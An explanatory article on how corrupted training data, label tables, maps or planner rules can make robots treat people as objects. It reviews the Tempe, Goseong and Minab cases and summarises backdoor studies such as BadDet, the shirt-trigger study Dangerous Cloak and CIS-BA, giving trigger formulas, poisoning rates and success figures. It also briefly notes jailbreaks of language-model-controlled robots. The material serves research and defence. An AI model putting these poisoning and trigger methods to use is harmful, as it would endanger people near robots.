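# Data tampering that makes robots mistake people for objects

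## Where a robot stores the difference between a person and an object

Robots that share space with people, such as warehouse vehicles, inspection robots and household machines, often treat a person differently from a pallet or a chair. They keep further away, slow down, and do not try to pick the person up. This difference depends on a stored or learned category in the software that marks things in the scene as people or objects. Anyone who can change the category can change what the robot does. A category flip is a change that makes a system assign a person to a non-human category, or the reverse.

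The idea appeared in fiction before it appeared in engineering. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being. In his later novels, the people of the planet Solaria get around the law without changing it, by telling their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human.

### From sensor to movement

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots built on large AI models, divides such a robot into seven components. Perception turns the scene s into an observation, written o = P(s). Planning combines the observation with an instruction to produce a list of steps, and the task planner that does this is now often a language model. A policy module chooses the next action, kinematics control converts it into motions that the body can make, and execution drives the motors. Middleware carries messages between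 these parts, and outside infrastructure supplies cloud services, memory and software. Planning and policy take o as their input, not s itself, so a mistake in how perception labels a person passes to the later components unless one of them has its own view of the scene.

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built a navigation system of this kind for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot and ran it among people in four staged situations. A person detector, a model that finds and labels people in camera or other sensor data, draws a rectangle around each person in the camera image, and a tracker links the rectangles over the last 40 frames. The software then locates each person using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It projects the laser points onto the image, sorts those inside each rectangle into three clusters to remove the background, and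 averages the dominant cluster. Another network predicts where each tracked person will walk over the next 2.4 seconds and outputs 20 possible trajectories.

The robot combines the results in a cost map, a grid over the floor in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it is to go there. Anything with height that the lidar registers fills its cell, whether it is a person or a cupboard. For detected humans only, the robot also adds their predicted positions, with weights that fall from 0.8 to 0.1 over the prediction period. A path search then generates three to six routes, a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) picks the most considerate one, and a controller sets the velocity. When a pedestrian comes straight at the robot, the controller makes the robot do more of the swerving.

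### The places that hold the category

The category "person" begins as an annotation in a training set. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) represents each annotated object in an image as five values: its class and the coordinates of two corners of a rectangle around it. Only the class value marks the object as a pedestrian rather than a traffic cone. Training turns these annotations into model weights, the numerical parameters that determine the detector's output, and the category is then no longer stored in a single place.

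A robot's detector may identify a person only by a code. Much robot software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source middleware. Its *ObjectHypothesis* message, a standard format for one detected object, contains a class identifier and a confidence score. The readable name is stored in a separate database, which, according to ROS's *VisionInfo* definition, can be as simple as a table that maps identifiers to names. ROS's *VisionClass* defines one row of such a table, a number and a word. If someone swaps the names for "person" and an object, people will be labeled as that object even if the detector works perfectly. The database has a version counter, which lets other programs check that they are using the same table as the detector. This check catches accidental mismatches, but not an edit that leaves the counter unchanged.

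Some newer detectors have no fixed list of categories. *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models*, by McDonald and Yu, describes one that Boston Dynamics fitted to Spot. It accepts any text or image as a prompt and finds whatever matches in the camera view, so a short description or a few pictures are enough to add a new hazard. The category then depends on both the wording of the prompt and the associations the model has learned between words and images.

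A robot can store category labels for places and things in a semantic map. *Social 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) adds relations between people to such a map, for instance that two of them are talking. The path planner then adds a penalty around the line between the two, equal to C × (1 − d/R) at distance d from the line and zero beyond distance R. In a staged scene, this penalty was enough to send the planned path around the pair instead of between them. Relabeling one of the two people as an object removes the relation and therefore the penalty.

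A knowledge base holds facts or documents that a robot's planner looks up when it decides what to do. Such lookups make it possible to change the information a model uses without retraining it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attacker who can write to the knowledge base can also change that information without retraining the model.

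The last place a robot stores the difference is in its planner's rules. Autoware's *Tuning planning*, a guide to open-source software for self-driving vehicles, shows a settings file in which one line turns steering around pedestrians on or off. The guide turns it off for a campus with many pedestrians, because its engineers did not want the vehicle to swerve around them. That is a legitimate choice, and the vehicle can still stop for objects it detects. But it shows that changing one word in a text file can alter how a vehicle responds to a person it has correctly labelled.

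### Models that may hold no label

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes VLAs as uniting perception, language understanding and action in one network. Such a network can produce a movement without first producing a class number or any message containing the word "person".

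A vision-language-action model (VLA) may still store the difference between a person and an object, even if its only final output is action tokens, the coded pieces of a movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examined the internal vectors of such a VLA and found recognisable patterns, many of them semantic, at about the same rate as in the vision-language model from which the VLA came. The meaning is spread through the weights, so an engineer can't look it up in a table.

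*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the internal activations of several VLAs to see whether the activations contained the right answer to a task. The results suggest that a model can hold the relevant information and still fail to turn it into the right action. The study tested categories such as attributes, emotion and counting, so it bears only indirectly on human safety. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) is more directly relevant. Its experimenters let people move about freely while a VLA controlled an industrial arm and a soft robot, and found "zero influence" on the task as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace. The paper counts this as robustness, which is accurate for task completion, but the result gives no sign that the model moves more carefully when a person is beside the robot.

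### What depends on the label

The first place a robot stores the difference between a person and an object is in its predictions of how they will move. In a planning test on ten scenes with known positions, Fang and colleagues shortened the time over which their system predicts where people will walk. The share of sampled paths that cut through a group of people rose from 8.89% with the full 2.4 seconds to 21.11% with 1.2 seconds and 39.17% with no prediction. These figures measure interrupted groups, not collisions, but the last is a fair guide to what happens when a planner treats people as stationary objects.

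The distance a robot keeps can also differ between people and objects. According to Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*, the base robot tries to stay about 7.5 cm from nearby obstacles, and an operator can add a cushion of up to 50 cm. Fang and colleagues count anything within 25 cm of a person as a violation of personal space, and they drew a square zone 1.8 metres wide around a person on a ladder. If the software handles a person as an ordinary obstacle, the robot could keep only about 7.5 cm away.

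A robot's speed and stopping can also depend on the category. IMechE, the British engineering institution, reports that Spot with a lidar payload can detect moving objects, signal to them, keep a safe distance and proceed with more caution. In Autoware, whether a vehicle stops for an object depends partly on the object's type, according to ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* page. Some planners also distinguish between pedestrians. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) adjusts the cost map according to whether a pedestrian is paying attention, which can help avoid a collision.

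Finally, the label determines what the robot may do. McDonald and Yu give each category its own rules: Spot may step over a wire but not on it, may walk through a puddle if no other way is clear, and must stay away from ladders. On a robot with an arm, the same kind of rules would determine what it may lift, push or grip, such as a box.

Suppose a person is walking two metres in front of a robot designed like that of Fang and colleagues, and the detector outputs "box". (They did not run this case; it follows from the design.) The laser pulses still bounce off the body, so the cost map still marks those cells as occupied, and the planner will not route the robot straight through the person's current position. But the tracker starts no human track and the prediction network receives no input, so the cells the person is about to enter stay marked as free. At a walking speed of 1.3 metres per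 second, the person would cover about three metres within the prediction time, which is more than the distance between them and the robot. The vision-language model works from the camera image and might detect the person, but it can only choose among routes already permitted by the faulty map. The controller adjusts the robot's velocity in response to human states, but here it receives none.

The mistake may also persist after the encounter. If the robot keeps a semantic map, it records the person as a "box" at a particular position. A task planner asked to clear the boxes from the corridor will then add that position to its list. A protective stop that reacts to distance alone could still halt the robot.

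### Who can change which store, and when

Four terms describe deliberate ways to cause such a mistake. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues use "label flipping" for the narrow form in which the attacker can change only the training labels. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be an object, a word, a pattern or a robot position. An evasion attack is an input made to fool an unaltered model.

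Poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens after deployment. A backdoor planted through poisoned data involves both, because someone has to corrupt the data first and present the trigger later. The person who corrupts the data may have no connection to the developer. In the threat model of Chan and colleagues, the attacker publishes a dataset in which a small share of the images and labels is false, and has no access to the training.

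The table sets the stores against the people who could reach them. "Insider" means anyone with legitimate access at the developer or the operator.

| Store | Who could corrupt it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations in the training set | Data supplier, insider | Before training |
| Model weights | Model supplier; data supplier, by way of the annotations; network intruder or insider who replaces the file | Before installation or at an update |
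| List of class names | Model supplier, insider, network intruder | At installation, or later if the file can be overwritten |
| Text descriptions for the detector | Insider, network intruder | During set-up or operation |
| Map entries | Bystander, through what the sensors record; network intruder; insider | During operation, with effect until the robot maps the place again |
| Knowledge base facts | Anyone whose documents it takes in, network intruder, insider | During operation |
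| Planner rules | Insider, network intruder | At any time, often with effect from the next start |

A bystander has no password and little technical access but does control part of what the robot's cameras pick up. That is enough to carry out an evasion attack, which changes nothing the robot has stored, or to show a trigger to a model that a supplier has already corrupted. Gong and colleagues classify attacks by where the corruption enters rather than where the harm appears, so a vision-language-action model with a backdoor belongs to the model layer and a tampered Robot Operating System (ROS) security package belongs to the supporting ecosystem, even if both cause the same dangerous movement.

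### Wrong category, missed person, harm despite recognition

A robot can harm people in three ways that reports often fail to distinguish. Its software may put a person in the wrong category, it may fail to detect the person, or it may recognise the person correctly and the robot still does harm.

Chan and colleagues distinguish misclassification attacks from disappearance attacks on object detectors. In a misclassification attack, the rectangle around an object stays in place but its class changes. Their illustrations show objects being relabeled as "person", while the change that endangers people is from "person" to an object. In a disappearance attack, the detector returns no rectangle for the person.

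Whether a person is worse off being missed or being mistaken for an object depends on the robot's design. *G2-Nav* (2026) checks the laser points along the robot's predicted path against a list of known objects. Points from a known harmless object, such as a fence, cause no reaction, while points that match nothing on the list add a heavy penalty to the cost map and force an immediate response. The robot would therefore respond this way to a person the detector missed, but might not for a person listed as a box, whom it would still treat as a static obstacle. Autoware's obstacle-stop module can also react to raw laser points, and so to things that perception has missed, but this check is off by default.

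A robot can harm a person even when it correctly recognises them as one. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which Robey and colleagues jailbroke robots controlled by language models, bypassing their built-in restrictions, and made them carry out harmful behaviour. Better labels would not have prevented this. A robot can also harm someone it has recognised if a rule in its planner has been changed or if it is moving too fast to stop in time.

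The outcome alone rarely shows which of the three failures occurred. In one scene that Fang and colleagues staged, a person stood on a ladder wiping a glass wall, and a robot running one of the rival navigation methods hit the ladder. They do not report whether the method missed the person, treated the person and ladder as one object, or had the right information but steered badly.

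## Accidents in which a wrong or outdated category led to harm

If the machine kept a log, investigators can sometimes establish which kind of failure occurred. In the best-documented case, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. There is less evidence about a death at a South Korean packing plant in 2023 and a missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026. There is no sign that anyone deliberately tampered with the data in any of the three cases.

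### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber and reconstructed what the software had computed in the last seconds before the collision. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

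Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started again. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", treated them as stationary, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman. The table shows how the car classified her from then on.

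| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
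| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors tracked her for the whole 5.6 seconds, so the failure was in classification rather than detection. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the record of her movement across the road, which was the best clue to where she was going. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the wrong goal, because a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would normally stay there. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would move into the car's path.

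Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough to save her. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design made no provision for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from their measured speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians without interruption, so an intermittent correct label would have had much the same effect as a wrong one.

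The car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when the NTSB puts it 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. At those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, covering 26 metres while the braking builds up and another 16 metres after that. By the time the software computed a collision course, 1.2 seconds before impact, little more than 20 metres remained.

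Even then the car did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake at full strength only to soften an impact. Instead, the software sounded an alert and started a plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

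Two safeguards could have compensated for the wrong label. The operator was supposed to watch the road, but she had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, roughly the speed the car was going.

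The log shows that the classes were wrong and that the predicted paths depended on them, but not that misclassification alone caused the death. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed. The NTSB also faulted the company for not managing the known limits of its software, including the failure to classify her.

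Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only reduce the impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, though it fits the distances above.

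### Goseong, 2023: a machine that may have had no category for people

In November 2023 an industrial robot crushed a man in his forties to death at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The account that it mistook him for a box comes from the Yonhap news agency, which cited the police. Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023) quotes the agency as saying that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box". The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reports that it "apparently failed to differentiate him" from the boxes. The full headline of The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* omits this uncertainty and describes the robot as "confusing him with box of vegetables".

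More is known about the circumstances of the accident than about its cause. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. He was inspecting its sensor when the arm pushed his upper body against the conveyor belt, and he later died in hospital. The Independent reports that he had planned to run tests on 6 November but postponed them by two days because of problems with the sensor. The Korea Times dates the death to the Tuesday of that week, 7 November, which would be the day before the rescheduled tests.

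Kim reported for the Associated Press, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, that police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the robot, though they were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station, says that it "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" and that it simply moved boxes onto pallets.

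If Kang is right, a learned classifier was probably not involved. A machine that stacks boxes may need only a sensor that detects when something arrives at the pick-up point. Its designers assume that whatever arrives there is a box, and the software has no separate class for people. This is an inference from the police description. A false signal from the faulty sensor, or an arm that still had power during the inspection, would also fit the facts. All of these accounts date from the first days of the inquiry and are not conclusive.

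Cleaner training data can help a detector that confuses people with boxes, but not a machine that has no detector. Christopher Atkeson, a robotics expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the press when discussing this death that robots have limited sensing and so have little information about their surroundings. Someone working within reach of such an arm needs a stopping device that works independently of the sensor under repair.

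### Minab, 2026: a school listed as a naval base

In the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, people acted on outdated data. No robot or tampering was involved, but the case is relevant because the error was a stored category that had once been correct, and because the record shows that many people can handle such a category without correcting it.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

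The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and its report was still unpublished by late November, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of what is publicly known about its findings therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Their accounts have been fairly consistent. On 11 March, two people told Reuters that those who prepared the target had apparently used out-of-date intelligence (The Straits Times, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Later accounts mostly add detail to this.

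Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of a military base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and there was a separate entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a commercial image from 2018 that showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. It continued to list the building as an Iranian naval facility even though staff reviewed the site several times, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

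NDTV also cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there, so their reported age does not fully explain the error. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

CNN's sources said that the targeting software flagged records that needed re-verification and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to SAN. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later, and some of the data on those sites was more than ten years old. The military hit more than 1,000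 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large assault had left less time to check them.

Several reviews could still have caught the mistake. Military experts told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that military lawyers examine the standing target list and that human reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The staff responsible for preventing civilian harm never reviewed the site. Their team at Central Command, which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one, though SAN adds that a few of the posts were later refilled.

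The role of AI is disputed. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing targets. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blame people, but for relying too much on AI. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

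All of these positions are compatible with a wrong entry in a database that people maintained, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. It is still unclear whether people checked less carefully because they believed the software was checking for them. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This supports the possibility, because it suggests that Maven had not been doing that job, at least not thoroughly, on 28 February.

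### Checks that depended on the same label

In Tempe and Minab, the error came early, and the later steps worked more or less as designed on wrong input. Uber's software correctly applied its rule for unknown objects to a woman it had labelled "other". The missiles hit the compound that the planners had selected. A better path predictor or a more accurate missile would not have helped. The Goseong death may fit the same pattern, if the arm was responding to a sensor signal that did not distinguish a man from a box.

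Both organisations had checks, but few were independent of the error. A reviewer who looks up a site in the database that produced the target will find the same wrong entry, and so will software that uses that database. The 2019 note was independent evidence, but it was stored where the people building the target list would not find it. Volvo's emergency braking, with its own radar and camera, would have been an independent check on Uber's classifier, but Uber had turned it off. The operator was also an independent check, but she was distracted for a long time, which the NTSB describes as typical of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing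 military tasks can speed up such errors.

All three cases also ended in an action that nobody could reverse. In two of them, the correct information came too late: some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school, and Uber's software determined that the woman was in the car's path just over a second before the impact. By contrast, a warehouse robot that puts a pallet in the wrong aisle can fetch it again once someone corrects the label. Whether a machine needs an independent check therefore depends more on what it is about to do than on how confident it is in its label.

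The Tempe log is also relevant to deliberate attacks because a false label can endanger a person even if it keeps changing. Uber's software never kept one wrong label for long, and the repeated changes were enough to prevent it from predicting that the pedestrian would cross.

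## Corrupted training data in systems that detect people

Uber's software confused its object classes without any tampering. Someone who can alter a detector's training data can cause the same confusion deliberately and make it appear only under chosen conditions. Since 2022, researchers have done this to several common types of object detector, usually using public photo collections and in a few cases using volunteers walking in front of a camera.

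### How a detector learns from boxes and labels

Before training, a detector's output is close to random. The training program gives it an image, compares the boxes and classes it outputs with the annotation, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, write this difference, known as the loss, as a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = λ₁·L_cls + λ₂·L_reg + λ₃·L_obj

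L_cls grows when the detector misclassifies an object, L_reg grows when it misplaces the box, and L_obj grows when it detects an object that isn't in the annotation or misses one that is. The λ values set the weight of each penalty.

Training checks the detector's output only against the annotations. If someone changes a worker's class from "person" to "pallet", L_cls penalises the detector for answering "person". If someone deletes the worker's box, that part of the image becomes background, and L_obj penalises the detector for finding anything there. One such error has little effect, because thousands of correctly labelled people push the weights the other way. Many errors can have a large effect if they share a feature that the detector can learn.

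### Wrong labels without a trigger

Random label flipping gives the detector contradictory examples and lowers its overall accuracy. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), victims may notice the abnormal test errors, but only after they have paid for the training.

Label flips that target a single class are harder to notice. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a classifier on about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, after relabelling 48 trucks as cars. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data, and trucks were only about 3% of the recordings.

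The 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks available for training, so 0.5% understates the size of the attack. A developer who checked the accuracy for each class would also have seen immediately that the trucks were missing. The limit β applies to images as well as sound. People are the largest class in some public photo collections, where losing them would be obvious, but they may be rare in footage from a mostly automated warehouse.

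### BadDet and its four effects

A backdoor avoids even the per-class check, because the detector makes mistakes only when the trigger is present. Chan and colleagues set out the method for object detectors in *BadDet*. The attacker blends a small pattern into some of the training images:

x_poisoned = α ⊗ x_trigger + (1 − α) ⊗ x

Here x is the original image, α is the pattern's strength at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker also replaces the true annotation y = [o₁, …, oₙ], a list of the objects in the image, with a false one, y_target. The poisoning rate P is the share of training images altered. The developer then trains the detector as usual. Because the false labels appear only on images with the pattern, the detector can fit both the clean and the poisoned images.

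The four effects differ in how the attacker edits the annotation. Chan and colleagues tested them on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, and on YOLOv3, which does both in one pass. The training images came from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, public collections with 20 and 80 object classes. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced the intended result.

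| Effect | Change to the annotation | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC / COCO | YOLOv3, VOC / COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | Adds a box of the target class around the trigger | 10% | 98.1% / 95.4% | 98.3% / 95.8% |
| Local misclassification | Gives the object next to the trigger the target class and keeps its box | 30% | 88.2% / 62.8% | 75.7% / 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | Gives every object in the image the target class | 30% | 61.5% / 47.4% | 75.7% / 48.5% |
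| Disappearance | Deletes the boxes of the target class | 20% | 67.3% / 80.0% | 55.3% / 57.4% |

The 75.7% figure for global misclassification on YOLOv3 and VOC is doubtful because it exactly matches the local figure, although the paper's text describes global rates as lower throughout. *ODPure* (2026) still uses nearly the same categories but merges the two kinds of misclassification into one.

Making a detector report false objects is the easiest attack because the detector only has to memorise the trigger. Making it miss a person is harder because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image that marks a person.

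This difference also matters when a company downloads a detector and trains it further on its own clean images, as many do. Chan and colleagues simulated this by further training their poisoned COCO detectors on clean VOC images. The attacks' success rate fell to between 14% and 18% for the two kinds of misclassification, but stayed at 51% to 63% for disappearance and above 92% for false objects. Clean retraining therefore gives some protection against attacks that make a detector misclassify a person, but much less against those that make it miss the person entirely.

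### Turning people into things

Most of the BadDet experiments use "person" as the target class. A robot that mistook objects for people would stop or swerve for no reason, which is dangerous on a motorway but mostly a nuisance in a warehouse. The same method can make a detector label people near the trigger as objects if the attacker writes an object class into the annotation instead.

Chan and colleagues ran one such test, with "sheep" as the target for Faster R-CNN on VOC. Local misclassification succeeded in 85.2% of cases, compared with 88.2% when the target was "person". Global misclassification succeeded in 69.4%, compared with 61.5%. They give no separate figure for attacks on people, but "person" is the most common class in VOC, so local misclassification could hardly have reached 85% if it had regularly failed on them. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, found a similar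 pattern on DETR, a newer type of detector. Global misclassification succeeded in 86.3% of cases with "motorbike" as the target and 84.7% with "person".

A detector can output two boxes for the same object, so an attack with a high success rate can still leave the correct label in place. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated the local misclassification attack on three detectors with COCO images. The false label appeared in more than 99% of cases, but the correct one also remained in 45% to 76% of them, depending on the detector. A robot that gives way whenever any box is labelled "person" would still give way to a person in those cases, but one that keeps only the highest-scoring label might not.

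Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, adds a fourth penalty to the loss. This penalty grows when the detector assigns high confidence to the true class of an object that carries the trigger. It cut the share of surviving correct labels to about 3% or less, but the attacker must control the training program as well as the data. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. On two of the four detectors they tested with traffic signs, some correct labels survived even at a poisoning rate of 100%. On another, YOLOv5, ordinary poisoning worked better than BadDet+, so developers can't assume that an attack using only poisoned data will fail.

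### Distance, angle and light

Most of these results come from triggers digitally pasted into photographs. A trigger used against a robot would have to work through the robot's camera as distance and lighting change.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, tested this with clothing. They filmed volunteers and added 502 of the images to a training set of about 14,000. In these images they drew boxes around everyone except the person wearing a particular shop-bought T-shirt, so the detector learned to treat the wearer as background. They then filmed new scenes with a phone. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 90.5% of frames on average indoors, 99.3% in the open and 100% on a busy basketball court, at up to 10 metres. It still detected the other people in the scenes.

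The shirt worked only while its print was visible to the camera. When the wearer walked away from the camera, the detector found them normally. The shirt's success rate was lowest, at 83%, in the video where the wearer turned a full circle. Distance and lighting also mattered because they affected how clearly the camera captured the print.

Ma and colleagues also found that poisoned data alone could not make Faster R-CNN miss people, so they had to change the training procedure as well. Chan and colleagues made it miss people with poisoned data alone in 67% to 80% of cases. The results may differ because Chan and colleagues used a digital trigger and a poisoning rate of 20% rather than about 3%.

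Zhao and colleagues used the position of a person relative to a common object they are holding as the trigger, so the attack does not depend on a visible print. This spatial relation changes less with light and viewing angle than colours do. The attacker finds photographs in the dataset that already show the relation and changes their labels, without editing any images. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,779 of the 118,287 COCO training images (1.5%), labelling the people in them "stop sign".

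They then filmed people from every side at distances of 1 to 17 metres, in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun. On average, YOLOv3 misclassified the person in 99.7% of frames and the newer YOLOv8 in 99.2%, and the rate was at least 95% in every video. Versions trained to make the person disappear succeeded about as often. This is the most direct evidence here that poisoned labels can make a detector mistake a real person for an object when filmed by a real camera. Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the misclassification attack left a second, correct box in some frames. The attack also sometimes worked when it should not have. In one video, YOLOv8 misclassified the person in 11% of the frames where the relation was slightly different from the trigger.

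Other attacks weakened more when the trigger was physical. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on digital triggers, then tested them on photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger attached. With BadDet+, the share of signs that disappeared from the detectors' output fell from 93–98% with digital triggers to 60–85% with physical ones.

Liu and colleagues addressed the trigger's position and size. A standard backdoor, trained with the trigger always in the same corner, worked in 94% of cases when the trigger was in that corner, but in only 21% on average when they moved it around the image. Their version, trained with an everyday object photographed from many angles and pasted in at many sizes and places, averaged 91%. They too pasted the object in digitally for their tests, so the 91% does not cover real changes in lighting.

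Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues connected their detectors to a robot. Their phone cameras mostly stood still, while a robot's camera moves and shakes, which can blur a print or briefly hide part of a person.

### Why an accuracy test misses the change

This tampering has little effect on the results of a normal test, as an invented example shows. A company trains a detector on 10,000 warehouse images showing 12,000 people. An attacker picks 100 images (a poisoning rate of 1%), each with one person in a certain garment, and changes that person's label to "pallet". If the attacker had picked 100 people at random, the 11,900 correct labels would have outweighed the false ones. Because all 100 people wear the same garment and nobody with a correct label does, the detector gets 100 consistent examples in which that garment means "pallet".

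The company then tests the detector on new images of 3,000 people. If a share q of them wear the garment, the share of people the detector recognises is

R = (1 − q)·r₀ + q·r₁

where r₀ is the rate for people in other clothes and r₁ the rate for those in the garment. Say that r₀ is 90% and r₁ is 5%. If nobody in the test wears the garment, q is zero and R is 90%, the same as for a clean detector. If six people wear it, q is 0.002 and R is 89.8%. Two training runs on identical clean data can easily differ by more than that. Yet if someone in the garment walks past the robot 100 times, the detector will fail to recognise them about 95 times.

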